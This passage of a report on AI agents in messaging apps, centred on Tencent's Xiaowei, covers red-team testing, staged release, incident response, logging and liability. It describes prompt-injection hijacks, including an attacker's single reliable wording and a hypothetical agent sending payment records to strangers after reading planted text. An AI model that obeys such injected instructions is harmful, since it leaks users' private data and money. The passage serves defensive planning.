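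Even a test with 1,000 different wordings underestimates the risk, because it measures the average success rate and a criminal will use the wording that works best. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the others never do. A test of 1,000 random wordings has a 37% chance of including no working wording. An attacker practising on their own agent would find one after about 1,000 attempts on average. If they then used only that wording, all 3 million readings would result in hijacks, compared with the 3,000 expected from the average success rate of 0.1%.

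Testers should search for the most effective attack they can find within a fixed number of attempts, then measure how often it works on fresh accounts. After engineers fix the weakness it exploits, the next test needs new attacks, because rerunning the old ones would show only that the engineers had fixed the failures they already knew about.

### Releasing in stages

Tencent has released Xiaowei in stages, which limits the harm from anything its tests missed. In June, 财经网 found that Xiaowei showed a card and waited for the user to tap before sending a message. Sending a 9.9-yuan red packet (a gift of money) also required the user's password. Xiaowei could draft a comment on a video but couldn't post it. These are sensible limits for an early release, though testers would still need to check whether code enforces the tap before a message is sent.

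Tencent has since added users and features, but outsiders can't tell what results it required before each step. As late as 28 October, according to TMTPost, WeChat hadn't published the share of users who could see Xiaowei. A clearer plan would set conditions in advance. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Stage | Powers | Widen if | Withdraw a power if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and test accounts | Read and draft | No data leaves in 10,000 attempts by attackers who know the defences | Any private data leaves |
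| 10,000 volunteers | Send messages after approval | Users complete at least 95% as many tasks as without the safeguards | Any message goes out without approval |
| 1% of users | Pay up to 200 yuan a day, with a password | Fraud per million orders is no higher than for orders without an agent | Fraud is clearly higher |
| Everyone | Higher limits that users choose | | The same conditions apply |

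At each step, the company should give the agent more powers or more users, but not both, so that it can tell which change caused a problem.

A trial with no attacks may not mean the agent is safe, because few criminals will bother to attack 10,000 volunteers. The company should therefore keep attacking its own test accounts throughout the release. It also needs a large sample to measure fraud. If ordinary orders produce ten frauds per million, 100,000 agent orders at the same rate would produce about one, and the company couldn't tell a doubled rate from chance.

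Engineers need to be able to withdraw an agent's powers quickly. Before each stage of the release, they should practise switching off one power for a group of test accounts and time how long it takes.

### The first hours of an incident

Suppose that at 9:00 one morning, Tencent's permission checks start blocking hundreds of messages in which Xiaowei is trying to send payment records to strangers. Other messages have already got through. A reasonable response might look like this:

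1. At 9:15, the engineer on duty stops Xiaowei from sending messages for every user. People can still chat and pay. She also pauses scheduled tasks, in case the attack has planted some.
2. At 9:30, her team stops the automatic deletion of relevant logs and copies them, along with the versions of the model and filters in use. It does this before anyone installs a fix.
3. By 10:00, investigators have listed the accounts that received the records. They look for the text that the affected agents read just before sending, then for every other agent that read it. Some of those agents may have saved the instruction without acting on it yet.
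4. By 10:30, the payments team has checked whether the attack also changed any orders. It cancels the ones that shops haven't fulfilled and freezes money that the attacker hasn't withdrawn.
5. At 11:00, WeChat warns the affected users. The notice tells them what left their account and what to do next.
6. By 13:00, Tencent has reported the incident to the regulator, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

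The engineer needs permission to do the first step without calling a meeting. The switch should also work from Tencent's servers, as the block on WeWorm did, because many people take days to update an app.

The warning should come from WeChat's own code, not from Xiaowei, whose memory may still contain the attacker's text. It shouldn't include a link, because scammers will send copies of the warning with their own links.

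Tencent can refund a payment, but it can't recover private records that Xiaowei has sent to a stranger. Before it lets Xiaowei send messages again, Tencent should test the fix against hundreds of variants of the attack. It should then turn sending back on for a small group of users first.

The same wording may work in other apps, so companies should also warn each other. In November, Tencent and 19 other organisations, including Alibaba, Ant and Huawei, launched a pact that calls for handling incidents jointly and cutting off agents that behave abnormally. The pact isn't binding, according to a report carried by DoNews.

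### Logs and the promise not to store chats

Investigators can do little without logs, but some of the most useful ones would break a promise not to keep users' messages.

| Log | What it helps with | Does it conflict with the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account, function called, model version | Finding affected users | No, though it reveals habits |
| Payee, amount, address, approval screen | Reversing payments and settling disputes | Usually not |
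| ID of each message the agent read | Finding the sender | No, but it shows who wrote to whom |
| Fingerprint of each message | Finding the same text in other chats | Partly, because the company can check whether someone received a known text |
| Full input to the model | Reproducing the attack | Yes |
| The model's reasoning, summaries and memory | Seeing why it obeyed | Yes, if they repeat the chat |

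The logs should also record whether the user or the agent took each action. Banks couldn't make this distinction with the Doubao phone.

A WeChat employee said in September that Xiaowei doesn't keep the original messages after analysing them. In November, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun described a system in which the company records every data access, tool call and task an agent performs. Both statements can be true if the logs contain message IDs but no text, but the logs will include people's chats if they contain everything the tools returned.

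A good compromise would be to keep an encrypted copy of the model's full input on the user's phone for 30 days. After an incident, the user could choose to send it to investigators. Some users would refuse or would have lost their phones, but investigators would probably need only a few copies to understand the attack.

Finding the affected users would be harder on WhatsApp because Private Processing leaves no record of them on Meta's servers. Meta would have to send a fingerprint of the hostile message to every user's phone, which would then check whether its agent had read that message.

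China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. Keeping a record of events without message text may satisfy this rule, but deleting everything immediately would break it.

### Rules in China, the EU and Singapore

Several laws on data and security already apply to agents, and their deadlines for reporting an incident are short:

| Law | When a company must report | Deadline |
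|---|---|---|
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Large incidents, such as a leak affecting a million people or a loss of 5 million yuan | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
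| Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act | Breaches that affect at least 500 people or are likely to cause significant harm | Three days after concluding that it must report |

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. It probably covers some prompt injections, but the law was written with ordinary software bugs in mind, and a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions is harder to classify.

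Three Chinese government bodies also issued guidelines specifically for AI agents on 8 May (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Under the guidelines, as translated by Coinlive, users keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and the agent must stay within what they authorised. Regulators can require registration, testing and recalls in sensitive fields, while everyday uses rely mainly on companies' own testing. Xiaowei both orders lunch and moves money, so it could fall under either approach.

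In an order dated 27 June, China's standards authority gave the drafters of the mandatory standard 18 months, until about the end of 2027 (国家标准委, 2026). The order names the standard and the organisations writing it but sets no security requirements.

Until then, companies have voluntary guidance. In June, Xinhua, a government research institute and others published a guide that sorts assistants into five security levels and calls for penetration tests, in which testers attack the product. For financial services, it also requires a person to review any operation involving money. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes a draft standard that covers identity checks and access control when agents communicate with each other, as Xiaowei does with friends' assistants in Tencent's test.

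Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system. So if Lin's agent chats with Mei directly, Mei should know that it is an AI. An agent that orders food probably isn't "high-risk" under the Act, so the strictest testing duties wouldn't apply.

In June, the European Commission used EU competition law to order Meta to let outside AI assistants back into WhatsApp on the earlier terms, according to Yicai's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026). Meta therefore can't rely on shutting out every connected agent to improve security and will need to limit what each one can do.

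Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities direct online services to act against scams. A code under the Act requires services including WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to have systems for detecting and stopping scams. In November 2025, police directed Apple and Google to stop senders on their messaging services from posing as government agencies. They also told the companies to hide unknown senders' display names or make them less prominent than the phone numbers. The display name change should help people more than agents, which can still be misled if their software reads the display name and ignores the number.

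Singapore also published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, which offers guidance but does not direct messaging platforms to act. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office describes the framework as more bottom-up than China's guidelines.

### Who pays when an attacker tricks an agent

The attacker owes the money, but victims often can't find the attacker. Who bears the loss then depends largely on whether the user authorised the payment, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for people who make payments themselves.

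| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid without Lin's approval | The payment company | Whether her general permission to the agent counts as approval |
| Lin approved an order with the attacker's address | Lin | Whether a misleading screen makes the platform responsible |
| The shop raised the price after she approved | The shop | Whether she can prove what she saw |
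| The agent sent her chats to a stranger | Lin, unless she wins compensation from the platform | How to prove fault and put a price on the harm |

China's E-Commerce Law requires the payment company to cover an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. EU law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence by the user. Neither rule clearly covers Lin if she entered her password for an order that an attacker had changed, and neither does Alipay's promise of compensation.

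Yicai's commentary argues that an agent's actions within its authority count as the user's own, much as a human representative's would. It cites an August 2026 decision in which an American appeals court treated the user, not the AI company Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon through Perplexity's agent. This reasoning helps people who want to choose their own agents, but it could hurt them after an attack because a hijacked agent's orders would also look like theirs.

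Lin could also defend herself by comparing her agent to a human representative. Under China's Civil Code, she generally isn't bound by what a representative does without authority, and she never authorised her agent to take an address from a stranger. But she is bound if the other side had good reason to believe the representative had authority. The restaurant received a normal order from Lin's account, so it could probably keep her money. She would have to seek compensation from Tencent, and it's unclear whether a court would treat a successful prompt injection as a defect in Xiaowei or as a risk she accepted.

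New EU liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a purely financial loss such as a payment to the wrong account.
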